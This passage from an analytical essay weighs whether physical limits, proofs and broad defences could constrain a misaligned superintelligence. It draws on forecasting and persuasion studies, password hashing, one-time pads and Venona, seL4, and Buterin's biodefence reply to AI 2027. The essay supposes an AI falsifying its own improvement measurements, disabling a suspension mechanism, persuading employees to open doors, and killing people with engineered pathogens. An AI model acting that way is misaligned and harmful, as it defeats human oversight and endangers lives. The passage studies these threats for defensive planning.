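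Defenders usually have no equivalent of a proof checker, which only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Someone vetting a plan for the physical world has to establish that none of its consequences is seriously harmful, including those that depend on facts they don't know. The eleventh-century observer could confirm with one trial that the air conditioner cools a room, but could not learn from that trial whether the fluid in the pipes was poisonous or what it would do to the atmosphere over fifty years. A computer model of the plan helps only if it includes the effect that matters, which the usual model of Thompson's chip did not.

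The reply is therefore strongest in areas like software, where engineers can sometimes state exactly what a program must never do and prove that it never does it. Even then, the proof covers the program as described, not the hardware it runs on. The reply is weakest for persuasion, biology and politics. Nobody has formally defined what it means for a conversation to leave a person's judgement intact, so a checker has nothing to prove.

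## The case that physics and missing information limit every adversary

The critics' strongest claim is that defenders may be able to prove a limit on the damage an adversary could do, even if they can't list its strategies or recognise a dangerous one. The proof must cover every strategy, so it has to start from something all strategies share. For example, they all need energy, and they all start from whatever information the adversary has.

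### What physics rules out

The most energetic chemical reactions release only a few tens of megajoules per kilogram of ingredients. The Hiroshima bomb released about 60 million megajoules, so a chemical bomb that released as much would weigh thousands of tonnes. A guard who finds that a parcel weighs one kilogram can therefore be sure that no chemical explosive inside it could flatten a city, however clever its designer. But the guard can't rule out a poison or a germ, because these do harm without releasing much energy.

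Thermodynamics limits computation in a similar way. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a result known as Landauer's principle. An attacker who tried all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of a 256-bit encryption key, erasing just one bit per try, would use about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than a billion times the energy in the mass of the Sun. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this limit. A quantum computer could cut the search to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, but one machine running a billion steps a second would still need about 10²² years.

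Most physical limits are much looser. Sunlight delivers roughly 170,000 terawatts to the Earth and people use about 20, so an adversary could use thousands of times more energy than we do before sunlight became the constraint. It would probably need far less. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century using only the energy in its victims' bodies. The speed of light is also a loose limit, since a signal can reach the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second. People disagree about how much physics allows in less familiar areas, such as molecular nanotechnology.

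Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, takes the argument from physics further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He says that every known physical quantity is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and he asks what evidence we have that "the limit is not us". He is probably right that intelligence has a limit, but we can't infer from this where the limit is, since speed is also finite and light still travels about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

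### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(tolerable error / initial error).

Suppose each bounce of a pinball doubles the uncertainty about its position, and a player can tolerate an error of one centimetre. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten bounces. Even if the player knows that position to within the width of an atom, the forecast fails after about 27 bounces. More intelligence would not help, because the player lacks information about the ball rather than reasoning ability.

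If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days. The real gain is smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster than errors in large ones. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

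Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, concludes that this limit on prediction places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Kaj Sotala quotes him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and accepts that the limit exists, but argues that humans may be far from it.

A second reply is that an agent can often do without long forecasts. A thermostat keeps a house warm without a forecast of next week's weather. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes a line attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." If errors double every two days and a controller measures and corrects the system every day, an error grows by only about 41% between corrections. Instability can help the controller, because a small push now has a large effect later.

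To steer a chaotic system, though, a controller has to keep observing it and be able to push it hard enough, and opponents may be pushing back. If a defender rolls dice each morning to choose a patrol route, no adversary can predict the route, or change it without getting access to the dice or the guards. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that must run for years without feedback, such as a single message meant to change how a particular person behaves ten years later. It is a much smaller obstacle to an adversary that stays in contact and adjusts as it goes.

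### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems become much harder as they grow. A salesman looking for the shortest tour of 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion tours to choose from, and no known method is guaranteed to find the shortest tour in a reasonable time when there are many cities. Computer scientists classify this problem, and many tasks in planning and design, as NP-hard. These are the intractability results that Pebblebed appealed to.

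The writer Ramez Naam applies the idea to AI systems that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway improvement.

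In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen objects that the AI could do better than this by copying itself. He also thinks every step of the general argument is questionable or false. The argument assumes that an agent's important problems are all in the hard classes, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that this brings only slightly greater rewards, which never add up to much.

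Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A shipping company would gain almost nothing from closing that gap. Complexity theory also deliberately ignores differences in hardware, which can be large between two agents facing the same hard problem.

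Small advantages can also add up. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with a 2016 engine rated 3358. The rating formula gives the engine an expected score of 94% per game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the engine would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Branwen also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that hostile robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

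This reply is convincing for logistics, engineering and strategy, where a nearly optimal answer is good enough, but much weaker for encryption. The defender picks the key at random, so an attacker can't rely on getting an easy case, and a key that is 99% correct is normally useless. But nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use is hard to break. Confidence in these ciphers comes largely from decades of failed attempts by human experts, so a superintelligence might find a route that defenders haven't listed here too.

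A smarter adversary might not need to break the mathematics of encryption. Branwen lists methods that didn't require this, which the US National Security Agency used according to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and got keys through legal orders or hacking.

### Facts that nobody can deduce

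Rolling dice to pick six words from a list of 7,776 produces one of about 2 × 10²³ equally likely passwords. If nothing the adversary can observe depends on the choice, its best guess has about a one in 2 × 10²³ chance of being right, no matter how intelligent it is. Unlike the security of a cipher, this limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about what is hard to compute.

This limit depends on the secret being random and staying secret. A camera may have filmed the dice used to generate a password, or the owner may be willing to sell it. Most secrets people keep in their heads are not random. Someone's plans and loyalties have causes and leave traces, so a better reasoner could infer more about them from the same evidence.

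Kelly argues more broadly that no intelligence could work out how the human body works just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because science needs data from experiments that nobody has done yet. That must be true of some facts, but how much it limits an adversary depends on how quickly the adversary could run the experiments and how much people have missed in the data they already have.

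It is hard to tell from outside whether a fact is undeducible. This came up when Yudkowsky replied to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In the reply, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that the real world is full of patterns, so it is not a random sample of possible problems.

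He illustrates this with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads next time is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If the coin is fair, nobody can do better than 50%. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate approaches one third, while a person who spots the pattern can predict almost every flip. A forecaster who knew only Laplace's rule would think the coin was random and biased, and that nobody could improve on the one-third estimate. People who say that some part of human affairs is unpredictable could be making the same mistake.

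### Are trained people already close to the ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they think, chance makes some errors unavoidable and people are already close to the best possible performance. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

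If they are right, forecasting scores should stop improving at a common level short of perfection. Near that ceiling, extra research, better models and pooled forecasts would all stop helping. The Brier score, a common measure, runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. If the best obtainable information puts an event's probability at 70%, the best possible average score on such questions is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. Sotala reports that the "superforecasters", the best performers in a large US forecasting project, improved from 0.25 in the first year to 0.07 by the end of the second. Unless the questions became much easier, the superforecasters had not reached the ceiling in the first year.

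AI forecasters started slowly but have since improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons in which bots trailed the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a prediction platform. The gap was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, with wide and overlapping margins of error. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said its professionals were still ahead and projected AI could pass them by mid-2027.

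On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centres, and entrants scored best by being closest to the truth for longest. The winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. As the Hindustan Times notes, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a four-month contest can't test forecasts over several years.

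In July the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the ForecastBench benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used human forecasts collected in a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

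These results don't settle the question, because both sides would expect parity at this stage. AI should catch up with people in either case, then stop if people are near the ceiling and keep improving if they aren't. One result does look like a ceiling. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined ForecastBench questions on which the forecasters had been given a prediction market's price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten the price, after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came close.

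But a market price reflects only what its traders know and how well they reason, so a better forecaster may be able to beat it. One developer reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, though, and with so many traders, some of the top results will owe a lot to luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, gives a more practical reason to expect further progress, which is that AI forecasters still have flaws that should be fairly easy to fix, such as being unable to open some web pages.

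To choose a plan, an adversary would also need conditional forecasts of what would happen if it took a certain action, while most tournament questions are only about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions roughly a year earlier and found that AIs did significantly worse on them. Experts expected steady improvement but thought that AIs were still behind the top superforecasters.

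### The persuasion experiments

The evidence against a ceiling is stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University and others, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted about something non-political.

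| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They then managed 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

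The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but consider this irrelevant in most areas, though it mattered a great deal in text conversations.

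In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio between the two effects is uncertain.

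*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion, this overstates the evidence. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by donating £1 or less to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 donation on the same grounds, noting that people often give to charity voluntarily. The experiments show that ordinary persuasion by text can exceed expert performance, but not that an AI could talk a guard into doing something ruinous.

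These studies do contain hints that the audience limits how far persuasion can go. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, another ten points would take more than 500 claims, which few people would read. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, the researchers offered those participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

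This should give a defender only limited comfort. An adversary that needs someone to open a door once succeeds even if that person later regrets it. It can also try many people. If each of 100 employees had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would is 63%. So an adversary can have a high chance of finding one person who will help even if its average effect on people is tightly limited.

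### Which bounds protect a defender

The limits that apply everywhere mostly rule out abilities an adversary doesn't need, such as unlimited intelligence, forecasting next year's weather or finding the exact shortest route through two million cities. The limits that rule out something defenders fear are narrower. They apply to a particular method, such as searching for a random key, under conditions the defender has arranged. An adversary that can reach the same goal another way can ignore them, so they protect people only where defenders can block the other ways or extend the proof to cover the outcome itself. Designers of provably secure systems attempt the latter.

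Nobody has established a limit on forecasting or persuasion that would constrain a superintelligence. The 2026 results measure current systems, so they set a minimum for a more capable one. The signs of a ceiling come from short text conversations and a single benchmark.

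## The case for defences that do not depend on a list of attacks

Computer security engineers have known for decades that people find ways into systems that the designers never considered. One response is to design a system so that its safety follows from a few assumptions, rather than trying to list every attack. As long as those assumptions are true, the system stays safe whatever the attacker tries.

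### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer to send the company with a delivery address. The friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for things like floods and lightning, not for someone deliberately looking for a weak point.

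*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton technology policy centre, discusses the reaction that unwanted ants seem harmless. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered it and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank account statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what might arrive at the address and recognising the danger. It could also have made it a rule never to use an address it didn't control. Unlike the first method, this rule works even if nobody is clever enough to foresee the trouble, so it suits a defender who expects to be outthought.

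The contrast between ordinary paranoia and the security mindset comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky. He treats ordinary paranoia as the easier half of what Schneier describes, and looking for mistakes in your own assumptions as the harder half.

Yudkowsky's security expert, Coral, explains why an intelligent opponent is much worse than bad luck. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of those make it misbehave, random inputs arriving a billion times a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. A smarter attacker will be better at this. If no such input exists, however, the attacker's intelligence is irrelevant.

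### A password file with no passwords in it

A login system has to check passwords, and the obvious design stores them all in a file. A paranoid designer imagines a thief reading that file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer needs the key whenever someone logs in, so an attacker might steal the key as well, or get the computer to decrypt the file.

Seven keys hidden in seven places would not be much better, because a single bug that lets the attacker read the whole disk would expose them all. A designer who assumes that the attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each key would calculate a one in ten million chance of finding all seven. If the attacker has a 1% chance of finding such a bug, the real chance is at least a hundred thousand times higher. The extra code for hiding the keys might even contain such a bug.

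Someone with the security mindset asks why the computer should store passwords at all. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and a good one is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The system stores only each password's hash, so a thief who reads the file finds no passwords in it. At login, the system hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

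The designer also adds a salt, a random string that differs for each user, to each password before hashing it. Two people who pick the same password then have different hashes, so an attacker can't prepare one table of common passwords and their hashes in advance. The attacker has to guess separately for each user.

Yudkowsky suggests writing down the reasons for believing that a system is safe, using only neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify because it states what the designer wants. Coral replaces it with two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which here means that it is at least as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ options, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The chance of a correct guess is then below about one in 1,100. The limit of a trillion tries depends on three further assumptions: the system rejects attempts less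 than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Multiplying these limits gives about 780 billion tries.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to see that the limits apply only to guesses made through the login system. Someone who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on their own computer, and at ten billion a second would get through all 2⁵⁰ options in about 31 hours. The designer therefore needs a deliberately slow hash function or longer passwords. With hashing, the designer still relies on assumptions, but there are fewer of them, and arithmetic is enough to check most of them.

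### Applying it to AI

Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to stop an AI from improving itself too far while its programmers were asleep. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that the designers shouldn't have to guess whether it would. They could make the system measure its own improvement and, after a fixed amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the result. For the same reason, he would rather list the methods an AI may use than the methods it may not use.

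Both suggestions help with an AI that works as intended but improves faster than anyone expected. They help less with a misaligned AI, which might falsify the measurement or disable the suspension. An approved list also works only if the operator understands what each method will do, and the eleventh-century observer did not understand what the air conditioner would do.

Yudkowsky thinks designers should build an AI that never searches for ways to hurt people, rather than rely on barriers of this kind. If an AI would hurt people as soon as it became able to, he says, its designers have built a search for ways to hurt people and are counting on it to find nothing. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI will never run such a search, and defenders preparing for a misaligned superintelligence have to assume that its designers failed to prevent it.

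### A cipher that intelligence cannot break

The one-time pad, a method of encryption, gives a whole message the protection of a randomly chosen secret. Unlike password hashing, it does not depend on an unproved belief that certain calculations are hard to reverse.

The sender and receiver number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and share a pad of random letters as long as the message. To encrypt, the sender adds each letter of the pad to the corresponding letter of the message, subtracting 26 if the total goes above 25. The receiver subtracts the pad to get the message back.

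Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QXMBVR. The message was ATTACK if the pad was QETBTH, and DEFEND if the pad was NTHXIO. Every six-letter message corresponds to exactly one pad that would have produced QXMBVR, and each of the 308,915,776 possible pads was equally likely. The intercepted text therefore fits every message equally well, so an eavesdropper who thought beforehand that ATTACK was twice as likely as DEFEND should still think so afterwards.

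For every n-letter message m, the probability of seeing ciphertext c is 1/26ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, intercepting c therefore leaves the probability of m unchanged. This result does not depend on the eavesdropper's intelligence or computing power. A superintelligence that tried every pad would end up with a list of every possible six-letter message.

The proof needs the pad to be truly random, as long as the message, secret from everyone else, and used only once. It covers only the secrecy of the message's content, so an eavesdropper can still see that someone sent a message, when they sent it and how long it was. The pad doesn't prevent forgery either. An attacker who can intercept the message and correctly guesses that it is ATTACK can add the difference between ATTACK and DEFEND to the ciphertext, so that the receiver reads DEFEND. The pad also can't stop a spy from reading the message over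 the sender's shoulder.

### How the Soviet pads failed

During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats and spies protected their telegrams with one-time pads. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) describes how American codebreakers read some of these telegrams. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn words and phrases into numbers, then added random numbers from a pad. This method would have been unbreakable if used properly, but the Soviet centre that made the pads had reused some of the pages. NSA's *VENONA An Overview* puts the number of duplicate pages at about 35,000. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suggests the cause was probably wartime pressure as the German army approached Moscow.

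When two messages use the same page, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the messages. In the example above, an analyst with both ciphertexts who guessed that the first message was ATTACK could work out that the second was DEFEND. Most wrong guesses would give gibberish, so a sensible result is good evidence that the guess was right. The Soviet messages were harder to read because the analysts recovered only code numbers and then had to work out what those meant.

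The American project began in February 1943. That October, Richard Hallock found signs that the Soviets had used some pages more than once. In December 1946, Meredith Gardner decoded a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists working on the atomic bomb. The project ran until 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations, which helped expose the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg.

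Success depended heavily on how many pages the Soviets had reused. The analysts could read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15% of those from 1943, and only 1.8% of those from 1942, when there was very little duplication. Differences in the codebooks and the volume of messages also mattered. But NSA says that passages unaffected by the Soviet mistake could never be solved, and the translations mark them as "unrecoverable". The codebreakers never had to refute the mathematics, which was correct throughout.

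The people relying on the pads also had no easy way to discover the problem. According to Hatch, the Soviets distributed the duplicate pages so cleverly that none of their own users noticed. A clerk in New York could follow every rule and still send a message that codebreakers could read, because of a decision at a factory thousands of miles away. A defender who trusts a proof has to check its assumptions, including those that other people are responsible for keeping true.

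### A proof about software

Engineers have also proved properties of working programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof about seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can reach). The kernel has roughly 8,700 lines of C, and the original proof, which a computer checked, took about 200,000 lines.

The engineers first wrote a formal specification, a mathematical description of everything the kernel is allowed to do. They then proved that the C code never does anything else, whatever requests other programs send it. This rules out, for example, a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has room for and so overwrites something important. The engineers didn't have to list the ways someone might exploit such a bug, because they had shown that the kernel didn't have one. Later proofs covered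 the machine code for some processors and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data.

These proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. In 2014 researchers showed that, on some memory chips, a program could change data it had no permission to access by rapidly and repeatedly reading nearby rows. In 2018 others announced that many processors leaked secrets through small differences in timing, a kind of leak that seL4's proofs don't cover. As with Thompson's evolved circuit, the hardware had physical properties that the usual description of it left out. The specification may also be wrong, since a proof can only show that the code matches it.

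The size of software is another obstacle to formal verification. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agreed that nobody can formally verify the operating systems that people rely on most, which have close to 100 million lines of code. AI systems that write long formal proofs may change this, and Buterin forecasts that cybersecurity will come to favour defence. But people often don't use the solutions they already have. Odlyzko pointed out that engineers know how to eliminate buffer overflows and have not done so.

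### Ten assumptions at 95%

Suppose a system is safe if ten independent assumptions are all true, and its designer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With only two such assumptions, it would be about 90%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the designer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

Assumptions often aren't independent. A careless supplier, for instance, might break several at once. If a designer is 95% sure of each of ten assumptions but doesn't know how they are related, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. So a designer who has proved a theorem and feels confident about every assumption can still be far too confident about the system.

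This is why Yudkowsky wants as few assumptions as possible, though he adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one. He also accepts extra layers of defence behind the main one. If the main argument has a 60% chance of being sound and an independent fallback would work half the time, the overall chance of safety rises to 80%. But a fallback that shares hardware or staff with the main defence may fail along with it.

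### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Proofs are of little use for biology, politics and human judgement, which have no formal specification. Nobody can remove the human body's need to breathe the way a designer can remove the password from a login system.

In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, Odlyzko (2010) goes further and doubts that guarantees matter much even for computers. He argues that people can't build secure systems and couldn't live with them if they did, because they insist on more flexibility than formal rules allow. Experts had been predicting a giant cybersecurity disaster for decades, but none had happened, and the world economy had done well with very insecure computers.

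He attributes this to the ties between computers and the rest of life. A forged signature on a fax rarely does serious harm, because deals also involve phone calls, meetings and bank transfers. Criminals make mistakes, and they make more when they bring in accomplices to launder the money. Society also slows things down when speed is dangerous. For example, election officials add paper records to electronic voting so that they can audit the result.

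Odlyzko therefore recommends almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's simplicity. He would "build dirty", with many overlapping checks, logs that intruders can't erase, and deployed code that confuses attackers. In the 2019 interview he also recommended recovery and deterrence. He thought a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" would surely come one day, and wanted governments to focus on resilience, which also helps after a solar storm or an earthquake.

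This is persuasive as an account of security against human attackers. PayPal, for example, did not foresee how serious fraud would become, but learned to fight it and prospered. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's second dialogue, similarly says that large companies lose some money to fraud every year, treat it as a small cost, and decline the more elaborate precautions their security experts would like.

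Several parts of the explanation would be weaker against a superintelligence. It might make fewer mistakes than human criminals, and it could use copies of itself where they need accomplices. Confusing code is a good defence only if it confuses the attacker more than the people who maintain it. Deterrence works only if the adversary has something to lose and believes that someone will be able to retaliate. Delays still look useful, because an attacker can't speed up a hand count of paper ballots just by thinking faster. But defenders have to put the delays in place beforehand and keep them when faster systems would be more convenient.

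In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) accepts much of Odlyzko's description of the past but worries that the future will be different. He expects automation, autonomy and computers that act on the physical world to make security "a matter of life and death, and not just a matter of data."

### When the first failure cannot be undone

A shop that loses 1% of its payments to fraud can raise its prices slightly and carry on. If a single fraud would destroy the shop, then at the same fraud rate it has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred payments, and it can't learn from the first fraud because it won't survive it.

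Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017) grants that if software doesn't destroy anything important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of limited resources. Odlyzko's evidence for muddling through comes from survivable failures like these. It shows that societies cope well with many small and medium-sized losses, but it can't show how they would cope with one that prevented recovery.

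Some failures are irreversible long before anyone knows about them. The KGB learned fairly early that Americans were studying its telegrams, and from 1945 it had an agent, Bill Weisband, inside the codebreakers' headquarters. The KGB could change its methods, but it couldn't take back the messages the Americans had already collected.

Guarantees slow development and limit what a system can do, though. In the second dialogue, Coral advises a company building trading drones to expect security to add at least 50% to its development time or two years, whichever is less. She calls even that very optimistic. She also reckons that OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. These are a fictional character's estimates, but any developer racing a less careful competitor faces the same problem. Coral doesn't think that more effort at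 the end would make up for a bad start. If the odds against success are a million to one, making them five times better still leaves them at 200,000 to one, whereas the same improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%.

The two approaches can also work together. Odlyzko notes that engineers can formally verify small systems, such as those needed to run reliable backups. A company with a verified backup system can be less careful elsewhere, because it can restore what it loses. Defenders could use proofs to make more failures recoverable, starting with the computers that control power grids, weapons and laboratories.

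That still leaves the failures that would be hardest to reverse, such as a lethal pandemic or a lasting seizure of political power. These happen in bodies and institutions rather than in software. A proof might guarantee that one laboratory's DNA-making machine rejects any order not on an approved list, but it could not stop someone from making the rejected DNA on another machine.

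## The case for broad defences against the attacks that can be named

Vitalik Buterin argues that even where proofs are out of reach, ordinary, imperfect defences could make an attack too risky for a superintelligence to try. In July 2025 he was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed.

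Buterin expects superintelligence to take longer than that, but his main complaint is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he says, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

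### An eighteenfold cut in transmission

Buterin's most detailed example is airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps that disable germs might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Constant background testing that detects infections within hours might cut it by another factor of 3, because infected people could isolate themselves at once. Strengthening the immune defences of the nose, throat and lungs might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. The combined reduction is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which Buterin gives as a range of 10 to 20.

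Buterin says his measures would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A disease's R₀ is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak shrinks if that number falls below 1. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18, so an eighteenfold cut would bring it to between 0.67 and 1. Buterin's claim is therefore about right at the top of his range, but after a tenfold cut measles would still spread slowly among people with no immunity.

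The three factors are his guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure is in place wherever people infect one another. If each covered a random 80% of those occasions, the combined reduction in transmission would fall from 18-fold to about 7-fold. That would still stop a disease with an R₀ of 3, but not one with an R₀ of 15. Testing also contributes more than its factor of 3 suggests. If the tests missed a new disease, the other two measures would cut transmission only sixfold, and nobody would know that they needed to do more.

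### Covering a class without knowing its members

Unlike most of the countermeasures in an attack tree, these measures don't depend on identifying the attack. A filter traps particles of a given size whichever germ they carry. Buterin makes the same distinction between kinds of test. PCR, the standard laboratory method during the Covid pandemic, copies genetic sequences that scientists already know, so it can't find a virus nobody has described. Other techniques read whatever genetic material is in a sample and can detect an unfamiliar sequence. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity* compares cleaner indoor air to fireproofing, which architects design into a building without knowing what might start a fire there.

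Defenders can cover a class of attacks in this way when every attack in it depends on the same step. An airborne disease has to travel through the air, however clever its designer. But the defence doesn't cover attacks that avoid that step. Cleaning the air doesn't stop diseases that spread by other routes. Buterin also says his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. He gives no figures for either.

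Few of these defences are in place. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls outbreak detection too reactive for the biological risks that AI creates, since health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends sampling wastewater and air and sequencing what is found. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost all the AI leaders it had asked named the same greatest fear, a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. They worried about people misusing AI before detection and prevention are ready. Such misuse would require AI much less capable than a superintelligence.

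### Software and persuasion

Buterin accepts that, in the short term, an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find a great many bugs. He expects defenders to gain the advantage once everyone has such tools, because developers can then find the bugs before they release the code. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. This is weak support for a forecast about superintelligence. The better argument is that developers can now prove some properties of code. In May 2026 he again argued that AI-assisted verification would improve security, according to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*.

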